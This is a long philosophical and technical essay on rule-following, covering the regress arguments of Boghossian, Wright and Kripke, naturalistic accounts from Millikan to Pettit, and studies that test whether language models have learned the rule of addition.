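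### The regress of inferences

Boghossian next supposes that someone has solved all these problems, and argues that the intention view still fails. The woman who answers her emails at once has a general intention, which does not mention the message that arrives at noon. To act on it, she apparently has to reason, however quickly:

- *Intention:* If I receive an email, answer it at once.
- *Premise:* I have just received an email.
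- *Conclusion:* Answer it at once.

But to draw a conclusion is to follow a rule, in this case "from 'if C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'". If following a rule always consists in acting on an intention, she must also intend to conform to this rule. That intention is general too, so she needs another inference to apply it to her thoughts about the email. That inference requires another intention, and so on, so she would have to complete infinitely many inferences before she could reply.

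In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a similar argument in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". Boghossian thinks Carroll's puzzle is about how anyone can justify a rule of inference. Boghossian's own puzzle is about how anyone can follow one, and it arises just as much for people who reason badly.

Wright accepts this regress and adds another about the premise. To conclude that she may castle, a chess player must judge, among other things, that neither her king nor her rook has moved. If all rational beliefs come from following rules, then before she can rationally judge that the king has not moved, she must rationally judge that some other rule's conditions are met. That judgement requires another in the same way, and so on.

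Wright finds a related difficulty in our use of simple words. If people used the word "pain" by following the rule "if you are in pain, assent to 'I am in pain'", they would need the concept of pain before they could learn the word.

Boghossian concludes that these five claims cannot all be true:

1. People can follow rules.
2. Following a rule consists in acting on one's acceptance of it.
3. Accepting a rule consists in having an intention, or some other contentful state, that represents what the rule requires.
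4. Acting on such a state in a particular case requires an inference.
5. Making an inference involves following a rule.

He does not think we can give up the claim that people follow rules, because we would then have to give up deductive inference, which his own argument has relied on so far. He also thinks that "following a rule" must mean, at minimum, acting on one's acceptance of it. That leaves the claims about acceptance and inference as the ones we could give up.

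### Ways to stop the regress

Wittgenstein wrote, "I obey the rule blindly." Boghossian takes him to mean that people must follow their most basic rules without representing what the rules require. If so, accepting a basic rule might be a disposition to conform to it. A person who believes *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" might just be disposed to believe *q*, as a glass is disposed to break, without having to infer that she should.

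Boghossian repeats Kripke's objections to dispositions and adds one of his own. If a telephone call interrupts the woman just as she is about to draw a conclusion, her acceptance of the rule should explain why she was disposed to draw it. But if accepting the rule were the same as having the disposition, the disposition would have to explain itself. A dispositionalist could answer that her schooling explains the disposition, but this would supply a cause without showing that the rule was her reason.

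Just moving the inference from the person to a mechanism inside her does not solve the problem. If the mechanism represents the rule and has to infer what the rule requires, the regress starts again. If it does not represent the rule, it is just a disposition. Wright makes much the same argument against Christopher Peacocke, who holds that people reach rational judgements by drawing on tacit knowledge of rules. According to Wright, any rational system must at some level make transitions that merely conform to a rational pattern, without consulting a rule that permits them. He calls this "brute rationality".

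A computer program may contain the instruction "if an email arrives, send a reply", but the processor does not need another instruction to carry out instructions, because its circuits already do that. So the regress need not prevent a machine from following a rule in the sub-personal sense. It is harder to see how a person's reasoning could be something she does for reasons if its most basic steps work this way. Wright thinks accepting this for all our beliefs would be a major loss. We value doing the right thing for the right reasons more than merely doing the right thing, and he thinks we should want the same of belief.

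The philosopher Alexander Miller denies that applying a rule requires an inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that someone trained in a practice can apply its rules directly. Reiland objects that the woman takes her policy and the email's arrival to support replying, and that taking one thing to support another looks like inference.

Tyler Burge suggested to Boghossian that a general rule can serve as someone's reason without any inference or further explanation. Boghossian is unsure whether this makes sense, though he sees no other way to avoid scepticism. Wright finds it hard to understand how anyone could apply a general rule to one case after another without some processing that amounts to inference. But he also observes that inference cannot explain every step from intention to action, because a person still has to act on whatever conclusion she reaches.

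Wright thinks it more plausible that some inferences do not involve following a rule. Valaris defends a view of this kind in *What Reasoning Might Be*. Suppose a woman knows that Socrates is human, and that if he is human he is mortal. She concludes that he is mortal. The rule she supposedly follows is about beliefs: if you may rationally believe *p* and "if *p*, then *q*", you may rationally believe *q*. But the woman is thinking about Socrates, not about her beliefs, and applying the rule to her beliefs would take more reasoning. Valaris proposes that reasoning consists of ruling out ways the world might be.

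If Valaris is right, the woman with the email can infer what her policy requires without following a second rule, and we can keep the intention view. This seems to be the way to stop Boghossian's regress with the fewest drawbacks, although it does not solve Wright's problem about the premise. Boghossian would object that a person who makes a deductive inference has a general reason for it, which would apply equally to any other argument of the same form.

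*What Is It to Follow a Rule?* also defends the intention view. It proposes that a built-in mental mechanism responds to the structure of a thought, and that the resulting step belongs to a basic practice of inferring.

### Following a rule without intending to

Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, thinks that philosophers are wrong to model rule following on a conscientious tourist, who reads about the local customs in a guidebook and tries to conform to them. The locals follow the same customs without consulting anything, and would have trouble spelling them out. Yamada sees no reason to believe that they consult a mental guidebook too quickly to notice, unless one has already decided that everyone who follows a rule is like the tourist.

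He also argues that an intention to conform is not enough. Jimmy, alone on a desert island, intends to jump three times if the President is in the White House. He tosses a coin, concludes from the result that the President is there, and jumps. Even if the President is there, Jimmy has conformed to his rule only by luck.

Yamada sets two conditions for following the rule "if C, do A":

- The person has some state that disposes her to do A, and she has this disposition because, when she acquired it, being in that state went with C's being the case.
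- If she came to believe that C was the case, this belief would dispose her to do A.

Someone who raises his hand when he wants to speak meets both conditions. He need not think about his wish to speak, since the wish makes him raise his hand. Someone who sweats in hot weather does not meet both, because her body responds to the heat and merely believing that it was hot would not make her sweat. Neither condition requires a person to represent the rule, so the person does not have to infer anything from it and the regress does not begin.

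Yamada claims only that these conditions are necessary. Someone with a spider phobia seems to meet them for the rule "if there is a spider nearby, feel fear", and Yamada leaves open whether she is following it. Most people would say she is not. The missing condition may be what Boghossian called rationalisation, since no rule is her reason for being afraid.

Ginsborg's account may come closer to supplying this. On her view, a child who writes 12 after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 is disposed to do so and also takes 12 to be the appropriate next step, without deriving it from a rule. Ginsborg intends this second feature to distinguish the child from an automaton. Reiland reports the objection that the child can give no reason for her sense that 12 is appropriate, so her response is still blind from her point of view. He also doubts that the account works for speech, because people can deliberately use the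 wrong word.

### Rule-following as evidence of intention

Suppose an office program answers every email within a second. An engineer finds a stored instruction to do this, deletes it, and sees the replies stop. She has good evidence that the program was following the rule in the sub-personal sense. She might then argue that the program follows a rule, that following a rule requires an intention, and that the program therefore has intentions.

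If the intention view is correct, only rule-following in the personal sense takes an intention, and the engineer has not shown that the program follows the rule in that sense. To show it, she would have to establish that the program intends to conform to the rule, which is what she was trying to prove. The point can be put in terms of probability:

P(the program follows the rule in the personal sense) ≤ P(the program intends to conform to the rule)

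If she is 99 per cent sure that the stored instruction produces the replies, but only 5 per cent sure that the program has any intentions, she can be at most 5 per cent sure that it follows the rule as a person does.

Her argument still fails if she gives up the intention view. If Yamada is right, the locals follow their customs without intending to, so proof that a system follows a rule would not show that it intends anything. His conditions also refer to what the person would do if she believed that C was the case. To apply them to a program, an investigator would need to know whether it has beliefs, which is hardly easier to find out than whether it has intentions.

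The engineer can still look for signs of intention itself. She might block the program's usual mail server and see whether it finds another way to reach the sender, as someone trying to reply would. If it does, this is some evidence that it intends to reply and that it follows the rule in the personal sense. But she would be counting the same evidence twice if she used it to show that the program follows the rule and then cited the rule-following as a further reason to think it intends to reply.

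## The amoeba and the speaker

A system that tries another route when someone blocks the usual one may still be very simple. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), the zoologist H. S. Jennings described how a single-celled organism that enters a harmful solution keeps changing its movements until it happens to get out.

The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium* can find food without any nerve cells. It eats bacteria, which give off folic acid, and proteins on its surface called receptors bind to the acid. The side of the cell nearer the bacteria is exposed to slightly more of it, so more of the receptors there have a molecule attached. Chemical signals inside the cell amplify this difference, and protein filaments grow on that side and push the membrane outwards. The rear of the cell then contracts and follows. This process repeats, moving the amoeba up the chemical gradient until it reaches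 the bacteria.

The amoeba's movement fits the rule "move towards the side where there is more folic acid". If an experimenter replaces the bacteria with a pipette that leaks folic acid, the amoeba crawls to the tip, where there is nothing to eat. Its behaviour still fits the rule, but an observer might say that something has gone wrong.

A native English speaker says "she walks" but "they walk". Her speech fits the rule "add *-s* to a present-tense verb after *he*, *she* or *it*", though she may never have heard anyone state it. In Quine's terms, she is like the amoeba, because each behaves in a way that fits a rule but neither is guided by the rule, since neither can state it. Yet if she says "she walk" by accident, most people would say that she has broken a rule of her own language, while few would say that an amoeba broke a rule by crawling the wrong way.

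Part of the reason may be that amoebae are so small. After long study, Jennings was convinced that people would at once ascribe hunger, desire, pleasure and pain to *Amoeba*, as they do to a dog, if it were a large animal they met every day. If it were as large as a whale, he added, ascribing such states to it might save someone's life. He did not think this proved that amoebae are conscious, because he thought no observation could prove or disprove that. But an animal can want food without following a rule for getting it, so someone who agreed with Jennings about hunger would still have to explain what the speaker has that the amoeba lacks.

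### Six things a speaker can do

A speaker can state some of her rules, notice her own mistakes, correct other people, accept correction, give a rule as her reason for acting, and drop a rule. These abilities show in behaviour, so an observer can test for them, but simple mechanisms can imitate each one.

Stating a rule is the easiest sign of rule-following to imitate. A manufacturer could make a thermostat that plays a recording of the words "I switch the heating on below 18 degrees". The statement would be true, but the recording would have no connection to the switch. An observer could discover this by changing the setting to 20 degrees and checking whether the statement changed too. A speaker also doesn't seem to need to be able to state a rule to follow it, if people who correct their own sentences are following rules that only linguists can state.

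A speaker who says "she walk, I mean walks" has noticed a mistake. A printer with a camera could likewise inspect each page and reprint any smudged ones. The speaker differs from the printer mainly in how many ways she can respond. She may repeat the word, apologise, laugh, or decide the slip is not worth correcting.

People are more selective about correcting others than a spelling checker is. The checker underlines "recieve" no matter who types it, but a teacher who corrects a pupil's grammar in class will probably let the same mistake pass at a funeral. A programmer could give the checker exceptions of this kind, but would need a very long list.

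Even a single cell can do something like accepting correction. Jennings reports that *Stentor*, a single-celled organism, stops reacting to a weak stimulus if nothing harmful follows it. If something harmful does follow, *Stentor* changes its behaviour and reacts more effectively the next time. But the cell cannot reject a correction, as a speaker can. Someone corrected for saying "she walk" may reply that people talk that way at home in Norwich, where some speakers leave off the *-s*. A program that checked corrections against a dictionary could also reject some, but it could not argue that the dictionary was wrong.

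If someone asks the speaker why she says "an hour", she may answer that "hour" begins with a vowel sound. Her answer comes closest to what Boghossian called rationalisation, where accepting a rule makes an action rational from the agent's point of view. But a recording could play the same words, and even a sincere speaker may have chosen "an" from habit and thought of the reason afterwards.

A single cell seems unable to drop a rule, though Jennings describes one that appears to. *Paramecium bursaria* contains green bodies that produce oxygen in the light. When the water has plenty of oxygen, the organism swims into dark regions without hesitation. When the oxygen has nearly run out, it turns back at the edge of the dark. It could be adopting the rule "avoid the dark" when it needs to and dropping it afterwards, but its behaviour also fits a single longer rule, "avoid the dark when oxygen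 is short". Jennings gives a causal explanation, in which lack of oxygen interferes with the organism's metabolism and this interference alters its movements.

An opponent could describe the speaker in the same way. If she leaves off the *-s* when acting as a pirate in a school play, her behaviour fits "add *-s*, except when playing a pirate". But she could also leave it off to win a bet, to tease her brother, or because a linguist asked her to, and the opponent would have to keep adding exceptions after the fact.

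An observer can learn more by testing the abilities together. Suppose someone persuades the speaker that "data" is plural. She may start to say "the data are", catch herself saying "the data is", correct a colleague, and mention the Latin if he objects. A single lesson has changed all these responses. If an engineer joined the thermostat, the printer and the spelling checker into one machine, she would have to change each part separately. Evans looked for similar evidence when he asked which sentences a speaker would learn or lose together. Wright's objection to Evans also applies here, since several responses can have a common cause that is not a rule. But a machine that passed this test would not be a simple mechanism.

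### Training and punishment

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asked how a child could learn her first language if speaking meant obeying rules. To obey a rule she would have to understand it, which would require a language. To learn that language she would have to obey further rules, and so on.

Sellars replied that behaviour can depend on a pattern without anyone obeying a rule. Auerbach, in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, quotes Sellars's 1974 definition of *pattern-governed behaviour*. Such behaviour has a pattern because selection has reinforced the tendency to behave that way and extinguished the tendency to behave otherwise, not because of an intention to produce the pattern. One of Sellars's examples was the honeybee's dance. Its turns and wiggles fit together because natural selection favoured bees whose movements did, though no bee intends to perform the dance. The amoeba's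 crawling is presumably pattern-governed too.

With a child, other people do the selecting. Her parents think she ought to say "red" when she sees something red, so they encourage her when she does and correct her when she says "green". They are following a rule, while at first she only comes to behave as it requires. Later she can criticise her own speech and train other people.

This last step matters more than the training. A man who teaches his dog to sit also has a rule in mind, but that does not make the dog a rule-follower. An account of rule-following has to explain how a child who has only acquired the right habits comes to treat some of what she says as wrong. Sellars also held that words get their meaning from rule-governed moves, such as going from "it is red" to "it is coloured". Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves are.

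Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994), argues that regularities alone cannot define a mistake. Suppose a speaker has said "she walks" 999 times and "she walk" once. This breaks the pattern "always add *-s*" but fits the pattern "add *-s* except on that one occasion". If a norm were just a regularity in what she does, nothing would make the first pattern her norm rather than the second. An observer can therefore count something she says as a mistake only if he already knows which pattern is her norm. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) calls this argument the gerrymandering objection and traces it to Kripke.

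Brandom therefore considers how people treat one another's behaviour. In one of his examples, members of a community may enter a hut only if they show a leaf from a certain tree, and the others beat anyone who goes in without one. The beatings would show an observer that there was a rule, even if he saw many people enter without a leaf. If he watched only the door, he might conclude that there was none.

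But beating people is also behaviour, and it has regularities of its own. Suppose the guards have beaten everyone who came without a leaf, and also one man who had a leaf. Perhaps they didn't see his leaf and beat him by mistake. Or perhaps their rule is "beat anyone without a leaf, and also that man on that night", and they applied it correctly. To tell which, the observer needs to know when the guards *ought* to beat people. He might look for someone who punishes guards for beating the wrong person, but that punishment would have regularities too. Each new layer of correction is more behaviour, and infinitely many rules fit it.

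Brandom accepts that punishment does not remove the need for norms. He notes that some penalties only change what a person may do. Someone who enters the hut without a leaf might lose the right to attend a festival, and nobody could understand that penalty without already understanding what a right is. In his view, every norm depends on other norms. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* objects that he still has to show how to distinguish people's attitudes of approval and disapproval without tacitly relying on what those attitudes are about. Otherwise his account assumes the kind of content it was supposed to explain.

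### A standard from evolution

People can go wrong even when they correct themselves, so Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, looks for a standard of correctness in evolution instead.

Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot until a female passes and then darts off to intercept her. Females are all about the same size and cruise at about 8 metres per second, so a simple formula tells a male how far to turn:

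turn = angle of the image on his retina − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, then 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so the male hoverfly turns through 130°. He does the same for a dried pea or a flying block of wood. Millikan doubts that the hoverfly calculates with any inner statement of the formula.

Suppose that no male hoverfly in history has met a female whose image moved clockwise across his retina at between 500° and 510° per second. All past successes then also fit the *quoverfly* rule, which is to follow the formula outside that range and do nothing within it. Millikan replies that males caught females and had offspring because they conformed to the formula, and that the exception contributes nothing to this explanation. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps her warm because of its lining, not its colour.

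She then supposes that all normal males have a blind spot and do not react to images in that range. They would all be disposed to behave as the quoverfly rule describes. But staying still in those cases never helped a male's ancestors to breed, so his biological purpose is still to conform to the formula, and he fails to do so whenever he stays still. Millikan's account therefore provides a standard that everyone can fail to meet at once, which dispositions and agreement in a community could not easily supply.

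Millikan's account also explains what the amoeba does at the pipette. She distinguishes a male hoverfly's *proximal* rule, which concerns the image on his retina, from his *distal* rule, "if you see a female, catch it". A male who chases a bird conforms to the proximal rule but does not achieve its purpose. Likewise, the amoeba conforms to its rule about folic acid but fails to find bacteria.

Evolved purposes can apply to situations that no ancestor faced. A rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding anything that tastes like soap, even if no rat has had that purpose before and an infection caused the illness. Jennings describes a bacterium that gathers in the infra-red and yellow-orange bands of a tiny spectrum, the bands that best support its metabolism. He argued that natural selection could not have produced this match, because bacteria never meet such bands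 in nature. Millikan could reply that bacteria evolved a more general mechanism, which reverses their movement when something interferes with their metabolism.

She hopes to explain human rule-following in the same way. To avoid the regress of instructions that Kripke's sceptic exploits, she holds that we do not represent our most basic purposes. She identifies them with biological purposes that we inherit or acquire through learning. This would also stop the regress of corrections, because whether an answer serves such a purpose does not depend on whether anyone corrects it.

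The argument works only if the quoverfly rule is more complicated than the formula, and not just more complicated to state in English. Millikan openly assumes this. The assumption resembles Lewis's claim that addition is more natural than quaddition, and a sceptic who rejects one will reject the other.

Her standard is also weaker than normative guidance. A heart that beats irregularly is failing at what hearts are for, but it does not hold itself to a rule. Nor does the hoverfly with the blind spot treat staying still as a mistake. A speaker, however, may be embarrassed at having said "she walk".

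Finally, a purpose that depends on history may not show in present behaviour. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. Swampman would talk like Davidson, correct his own slips and argue about grammar. On Millikan's account, though, he would have no purposes when he first appeared, and so could not yet make a mistake. Some philosophers think this refutes her view. Even if she is right, no behavioural test could tell Swampman from Davidson.

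### Acting without representing

Millikan gives single cells and people standards of the same basic kind. In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), Jerry Fodor tried to describe what he thought was a sharp difference between them. A paramecium responds to properties such as the intensity of light, which laws of nature connect to its movements. People also respond to properties that figure in no law, such as, in one of Fodor's examples, being a crumpled shirt. No sense organ detects this property directly, so a person has to work out that something is a crumpled shirt from other things she can see. Fodor concluded that she must represent it as a crumpled shirt, while nothing the paramecium does requires a similar explanation.

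By this test, the English speaker differs from the amoeba. The amoeba responds to folic acid, but the speaker adds *-s* to the verb after a singular subject, and no law of physics or chemistry refers to singular subjects. Applying the test requires deciding what counts as a law, which is difficult outside physics. The test also leaves normative guidance unexplained, because a person can recognise crumpled shirts without following any rule about them.

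Tyler Burge agrees that paramecia do not represent the world, but he thinks they can act. In "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), he distinguishes what an organism does from what merely happens to it or inside it. A paramecium is not acting when it drifts with the current, but it is when it swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface in a coordinated way. The whole organism is then active, and its activity serves its needs. Such an act can succeed or fail by what Burge calls *natural norms*, which the organism need not know about.

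If Burge is right, Jennings was partly right. The amoeba would literally be going after its food, though it might have no desire for food and no idea of it. Evidence that a system acts would then not be enough to show that it has intentions.

### Correction among people

Hannah Ginsborg proposes a kind of normativity more basic than rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She does not try to define mistakes by corrections or by evolution. A child can feel that 12 is the right number to write after 10 without having any idea of a rule for adding two. If she had to grasp the rule first, it would be hard to see how she could learn it from examples. Because the child isn't applying a further rule when she feels that 12 is right, her feeling doesn't start another regress.

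This attitude can show in behaviour, as when the child protests at an adult counting "10, 12, 15". But a device could beep just as reliably whenever a number differed from its prediction. Ginsborg could say that the device does not take anything to be wrong, but an observer could not learn this from the beeps. Smith, who always forgets to carry, is another problem for her account. He feels that 28 is the appropriate answer to 19 + 19, just as other people feel that 38 is. This feeling may distinguish him from an automaton, but it does not make 28 a mistake.

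In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) looks for the missing standard in how people deal with one another. He asks how people can deliberately track a property they cannot define, such as being crimson or being a game. He imagines creatures much like us who do not yet follow rules, and argues that three ordinary practices would lead them to start. This is a thought experiment, not a history. David Lewis explained conventions in a similar way, by imagining people who have no conventions and repeatedly have to decide which side of the road to take when they meet.

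Pettit's creatures first become sensitive to a class of things, as an animal can through conditioning. They also pursue goals together that none could achieve alone, and this can make them aware of the class as something in its own right. Because they teach and learn from one another, they can recognise that if two of them disagree about whether something belongs to the class, at least one is not operating properly. For example, if a group is gathering ripe berries and one member keeps putting green ones in the basket, the others may discover that he is colour-blind or that he picked his berries in the dark, so they need not conclude that he is following a different rule.

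This is a better reply to the regress than another layer of punishment, because it involves looking for a cause of the disagreement. But the others must already have some idea of what "operating properly" means. Colour-blindness counts as a defect only if the task is to pick ripe berries, and not "ripe berries, or green ones if you can't tell". Alexander Miller has suggested, for this sort of reason, that Pettit's account may presuppose the rule-following it is meant to explain.

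Pettit also explains how someone can follow a rule while acting from habit. An air conditioner controls a room's temperature by responding to changes, and a person who follows a rule controls her own conformity to it consciously and intentionally. But she doesn't have to pay attention all the time. A cowboy may stroll behind his cattle, singing, and still control where they go, as long as he is ready to step in if one strays. Likewise, a woman may call something a tomato out of habit, bite into it, realise that it is a pepper, and begin to pay attention. Until something goes wrong, she may behave exactly like someone who has only the habit. To tell them apart, an observer has to make something go wrong, for example by hiding a pepper among the tomatoes.

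Other philosophers reject the search for a definition of mistakes in simpler terms. Barry Stroud argues that nobody could provide one, because it would require facts that a person could recognise without already speaking a language, together with rules for what it would be correct to say given those facts. Claudine Verheggen agrees, but thinks that philosophers can still say what rule-following requires. Developing an argument of Davidson's, she holds that speakers must be aware that they could be mistaken, and that they can gain this awareness only by using language with someone else about a world they share. If Stroud and Verheggen are right, no series of corrections amounts to following a rule, although corrections may still be good evidence of it.

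Kiesselbach (2020), in *On being bound to linguistic norms*, also explains correction from the participants' point of view. Speakers occasionally have to *calibrate* their use of a word. For example, one may tell another that anyone who calls a thing a dog ought to be prepared to call it an animal. Kiesselbach thinks such a demand is fair only if the other speaker has accepted the norm, or at least the practice it belongs to. His critic Reinikainen objects that this is circular, because the norms of a practice apply only to people who belong to it, yet those norms also determine who belongs. Kiesselbach replies that this is a problem only for someone who insists on explaining the practice from outside.

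Critics also object that a speaker can always escape blame by claiming to have meant something else. Kiesselbach imagines someone who says that a dog can be a plant. His listener supposes that by "plant" he means any living thing. When he says that some stones are plants too, she guesses that he means any physical object. She gives up when he includes numbers, laws and sonatas. A speaker could keep making such excuses for ever, but people would soon stop believing them.

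Kiesselbach also suggests when to stop treating someone's odd answers as mistakes. If she keeps giving them, nobody can convince her that they are wrong, and nothing like colour-blindness explains them, she is more likely to be following a different norm. Smith's neighbours could test this by putting 19 apples on a table, adding 19 more, and asking her to count them. If she counts 38 and crosses out her 28, they have reason to think she meant addition all along. If she accepts her count of 38 but still insists that "19 + 19" is 28, they should begin to wonder what she means by "+".

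## Tests of whether a neural network has learned a rule

Asking Smith to count apples would test her with a familiar sum in an unfamiliar form. Researchers test neural networks in much the same way. They often use addition, because everyone agrees on the right answers and there are too many sums to memorise.

A neural network is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one to add, an engineer starts with random weights, puts in 36 + 59, and measures how far the output is from 95. A training program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this for thousands or millions of sums. Nobody gives the network a method, and any weights that produce the right answers will do. One network may therefore store a table of the training sums while another learns a general way of adding. Both fit the training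 examples, but testing them on new sums will tell them apart. Such tests may still fail to distinguish two networks that have learned different general methods.

### An evaluation built on Kripke's challenge

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) compare a network's training examples to the sums Jones had done before she met 57. Her answers fitted both addition and quus. A network's correct answers likewise fit many rules, even if the testers choose sums outside the training examples. They therefore argue that a high score on a fixed list of questions can't show that a network has learned a rule. They propose testing two abilities that may let people go beyond the examples they have seen: *abstraction*, which replaces particular quantities with variables, and *recursion*, which applies a procedure repeatedly to its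 own results.

The tests covered ten language models, which are networks that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. The models had between 135 million and 70 billion weights, and none was among the leading models of 2026. The experimenters switched off the mode in which the Qwen3 models reason at length before answering.

One test used 214 pairs of word problems. The model must write a formula for the first problem in each pair, then use it to solve the second. In one pair, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so the formula for her income is (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. In the second problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each, so the answer is 205 × 17 = 3,485. When Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the second problems directly, they scored 91.6 and 90.2 per cent. When they had to use their own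 formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent.

With quantities of up to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score using its formulas fell to 43.5 per cent, probably because of its arithmetic, since it found as many correct formulas as before. It also scored only 45.3 per cent when it received the same list of quantities and solved the problems without a formula.

In two other tests, Barman and colleagues stated the rule in the question and checked the working as well as the answer. One test included questions such as whether three points lie on a line. The other used a procedure for addition: add the last digits and any carry, write down the resulting digit, drop the last digits and repeat, recording every step.

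| Model | Task | Right answer | Right answer and correct working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Geometry | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Geometry | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| OLMo-2-32B | Geometry | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Adding five-digit numbers | 90% | 24% |

Half the geometry questions had the answer "yes", so guessing would score about 50 per cent, and OLMo-2-32B may have done little more than guess. When Qwen3-32B added 55900 and 40560, it dropped the digits correctly but recorded the answer so far as 0, then 00, then 000. Its last recorded step implies a total of 100000, but it then gave the correct sum, 96460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its recorded steps, so those steps can hardly have produced the rest.

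Accuracy also fell as the numbers grew. Between 5 and 35 digits, Qwen3-32B went from 90 per cent to 39, and Llama-3.1-70B from 82 per cent to zero. Even a system that follows the right rule should get fewer long sums right if it occasionally slips. If the chance of a slip is the same in every column, a system that gets 90 per cent of five-digit sums right should get 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of 35-digit sums right, which is fairly close to Qwen3-32B's score. The same calculation gives Llama-3.1-70B 25 per cent, so something other than accumulated slips must have gone wrong. Qwen3-32B's recorded steps show that it was not following the stated procedure at all, although its scores alone would have suggested that it was following the procedure carelessly.

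Barman and colleagues also trained models on short numbers and tested them on longer ones. Lucie-7B was trained on numbers of up to 30 digits and got 98.6 per cent of such sums right. With one or two more digits it got 13.6 per cent right, and with three or four more it got 2.3 per cent. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and got no sums right at 23 or 24 digits. When they labelled each digit with its column, the model got 34.2 per cent of these sums right. The labels contain no information about carrying, so part of the original failure was in tracking the columns.

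The paper concludes that the models have not really mastered abstraction or recursion. That seems right for these models under these conditions, but the scores do not support Kripke's sceptic as directly as the paper's framing suggests. The sceptic's argument would apply equally to a model that got every sum right, and a model that fails on long numbers may be following the right rule badly. Barman and colleagues grant part of this when they say that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the number and whether it can apply the procedure.

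### Unfamiliar digits and revealing mistakes

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025), Yan, Lu and colleagues tested whether models could still add when arbitrary symbols replaced the ten digits. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.81 per cent of sums right with ordinary digits but only 7.51 per cent with the symbols. Some smaller models gave the right answer to *A* + *B* but a wrong answer to *B* + *A* for about a fifth of the pairs. The researchers conclude that the models were matching patterns and had not learned the rule.

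This conclusion is too strong for the disguised sums. A person who adds well would also do badly if she had to answer at once in an unfamiliar code. Models trained in extended reasoning lost much less accuracy. On a measure of whether the digits in each position were added correctly, the score of one such version of Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 45.5 to 39.6 per cent, whereas the ordinary version's fell from 20.4 to 0.1 per cent. The failures with reversed sums are stronger evidence that the models lack a general method for adding, since such a method should rarely depend so much on which number comes first.

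Yan and colleagues also argue that a system with a general rule should never do better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, as many of their models did. But Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found a more ordinary cause of such reversals. They asked models to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits and give only the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three. Its software splits a number into groups of three digits before the network receives it, and other lengths leave one or two digits over. In the same way, a person might add better on squared paper while still following the same rule.

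Most of the mistakes in this experiment were of two types. Sometimes a model misaligned the numbers, as if it had added 450 to 321 instead of 45. At other times it carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when a column added up to 10. The two types together made up 87.9 per cent of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. The carrying mistakes came roughly at random, as if a model had a fixed chance *p* of making one in each column that added up to 9 or 10. A sum with *n* such columns would then come out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2 per cent and *n* is 15, this probability is about 74 per cent.

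The position of a system's random slips in addition suggests that it may not be following the schoolbook rule, even though such slips look like those of someone who follows a rule imperfectly. A child who forgets to carry might as easily forget when a column adds up to 15 as when it adds up to 10. A system that *estimates* whether a carry is coming would go wrong mainly in close cases. Language models write numbers from left to right, so unless they work the sum out first, they have to anticipate carries from columns they have not yet reached. But carries alone do not determine how hard a sum is. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that some sums with long chains of carries were easier than more varied sums with shorter chains.

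### The newest models, and a test that can be finished

Models do arithmetic much more accurately when they reason before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 76.6 per cent of additions and 14.2 per cent of multiplications right with minimal reasoning. With maximal reasoning, it got 98.4 per cent of additions and 97.8 per cent of multiplications right. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had answered 217 of 220 problems correctly in a test reported in *Sketchpad* (2026), which included sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. Its three mistakes were on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, and the form of those answers did not show that they were wrong.

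The failures of 2025 did not show a lasting inability to add long numbers. But 217 correct answers are consistent with addition and with infinitely many other rules, and more answers of the same kind would not change that. *Sketchpad* describes an exception: a system that works in steps, where each step receives only a small part of an external memory and nothing else passes from one step to the next. Each step then has a finite number of possible inputs, and testers can try them all.

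Each step in column addition, for example, uses two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. If the system gives the right digit, carry and next move in all 200, it will correctly add numbers of any length, provided that its memory works and the same input always produces the same output. An exception for numbers above 57 would show up as a wrong result in one of the 200 cases. A small model built on this principle answered all 220 problems. No finite test can show that a model that writes out its reasoning in the usual way will correctly add numbers of any length, because each step may depend on everything written before it.

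A tester who has tried all 200 cases knows what the system will write for every sum. Kripke's sceptic could still ask what makes its symbols stand for numbers, but she could no longer base her doubt on long sums that nobody has tried.

Testers can also change the rule. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a way to teach a model false arithmetic. Under the new rule, *a* + *b* is the usual sum plus 18 if *a* is at least as large as *b*, and the usual sum plus 9 if it is smaller. So 5 + 3 makes 26 and 3 + 5 makes 17. A control uses the same answers shuffled among the problems, so there is no rule to learn. A model that solves new problems correctly under the false rule must be using the order of the numbers, which ordinary addition ignores.

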